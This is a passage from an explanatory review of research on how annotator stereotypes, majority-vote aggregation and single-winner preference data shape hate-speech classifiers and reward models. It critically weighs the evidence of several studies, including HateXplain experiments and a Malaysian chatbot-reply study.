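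Companies' reward models also favour some groups' opinions over others'. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested several on survey questions and found that they tended to favour the same groups, with a rank correlation of 0.67. However, how closely the scores matched people's opinions depended more on the reward model than on the group. The comparison does not show whether either pattern comes from the people who supplied the training data.

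### Stereotypes in raters and in classifiers

A classifier may also pick up beliefs common in a society. Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, looked for stereotypes in individual raters, in majority labels and in the errors of trained models.

In the first study, 857 American adults rated a typical member of each of eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims, communists and liberals, on friendliness, helpfulness, peacefulness and intelligence. They then labelled 56 posts from the social network Gab, seven about each group. Earlier raters had disagreed about all of these posts. People applied the hate speech label more often to posts about groups they considered more intelligent. Each extra point on the eight-point intelligence scale went with 3% more hate labels, or about 23% more from one end of the scale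 to the other. Ratings of the other three traits, which measured warmth, made no significant difference.

This is fairly good evidence that raters' beliefs affect their labels, because the researchers measured the beliefs separately from the labels and accounted for some people flagging more than others. The beliefs were also about the group in the post, so the result is relevant to CDA's prediction about targets, although the effect is modest. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest that people pay less attention to attacks on groups they regard as incompetent.

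The majority labels in the second study showed the opposite pattern. Posts that mentioned a group associated with competence were less likely to have a majority label of hate speech. The study used the full collection of 27,665 Gab posts, which 18 trained psychology students had labelled. The researchers estimated society's stereotypes from how closely each group's name was associated with words for competence in English Wikipedia, and did not measure the students' own beliefs.

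The students, who were mostly young, educated and liberal, may have learned to watch for attacks on marginalised groups. Or Gab's users may have attacked those groups more often. The first study avoided that problem by using the same number of posts for every group.

The third study trained three kinds of classifier on these labels, 100 times each, with a different random part of the data held back for testing. All three wrongly flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups associated with coldness or incompetence. One of them, based on the language model BERT, flagged every harmless post that mentioned bisexual people but hardly any that mentioned Buddhists. The hateful posts that the classifiers missed showed no consistent pattern.

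BERT could have picked up stereotypes from the large amount of other text it was trained on earlier. But one of the other classifiers used only weighted word counts from the Gab posts and made the same kind of error, so something in the posts or their labels must have contributed. If most posts containing the word "bisexual" are hateful, a classifier can learn to treat the word as a sign of hate even when every label is right. Together, the three studies show that stereotypes affect individual raters and that classifiers' errors resemble stereotypes, but not that the raters' stereotypes caused the classifiers' errors.

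### What a majority vote removes

Other research examines the effects of aggregation without information about the raters. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their choice. They disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set.

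The researchers trained BERT in three ways: on the majority label, on the share of votes for each label, and with a separate output layer for each of 106 raters. They then averaged the predictions of the 106 layers.

| | Majority label | Shares of votes | Layer for each rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unanimous posts | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Average confidence in certain errors | 71% | 65% | 50% |

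The errors in the last row concern posts that raters split between hate speech and offensive. The 22-point fall in accuracy on disputed posts mostly reflects disagreement among people about these posts. Muhumuza and colleagues treat the fall as damage done by majority voting, but they measured accuracy against the majority label, which is hard for anyone to match on disputed posts. When three raters split two to one, one of those raters picked at random matches the majority only 67% of the time.

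The confidence figures are better evidence that aggregation changes a model. With majority labels, the classifier learned from a two-to-one split as if all three raters had agreed, and it was more confident when it was wrong. Training on vote shares made it less confident without making it less accurate. An operator could use the lower confidence to send doubtful posts to a moderator.

Raters who split between the labels "hate speech" and "offensive" highlighted much the same words as raters who chose the same label, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words but chose different labels. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that these raters noticed the same evidence but differed over where hate begins, which would be a threshold difference. The same words can also imply different things to different readers, as in the housing comment. The dataset doesn't describe the raters' backgrounds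 or beliefs, so it can't show whether either explanation is related to their position.

Whether modelling raters separately helps depends partly on what the model has to predict. In *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), modelling 23 annotators individually improved predictions of each person's labels but worsened predictions of the aggregated labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped raters who tended to agree and trained a model on each group's labels. A vote among these models outperformed both a model trained on majority labels and a vote among models of individual raters. Some of the disagreement must therefore follow patterns that several raters share, but those patterns could just be differences in strictness.

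Preference data lose information in a similar way when they record only one winning reply per prompt. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians judged three chatbot replies to each of 107 prompts about subjects such as religion, language and work. Three of them saw each prompt, and each could accept any number of replies. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the three replies. A system that kept only the most popular reply would have counted the other acceptable ones as losers.

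Chua and colleagues suggest that the discarded replies reflect different cultural and practical ways of seeing a question, and they quote reasons that fit this. The 79% itself does not support the idea. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 replies they judged, or about 65%. If every judgement were an independent draw with that probability, the chance that at least two of three people accept a given reply would be

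3 × 0.65² × 0.35 + 0.65³ ≈ 0.72

and the chance that this happens for at least two of the three replies would be

3 × 0.72² × 0.28 + 0.72³ ≈ 0.81

The researchers observed almost exactly this, so the figure can be explained without shared frames. They did not train a model or use participants' backgrounds to predict their answers. But their result does show that the form of the question matters a great deal, since people who must pick one winner cannot record that they would also have accepted another reply.
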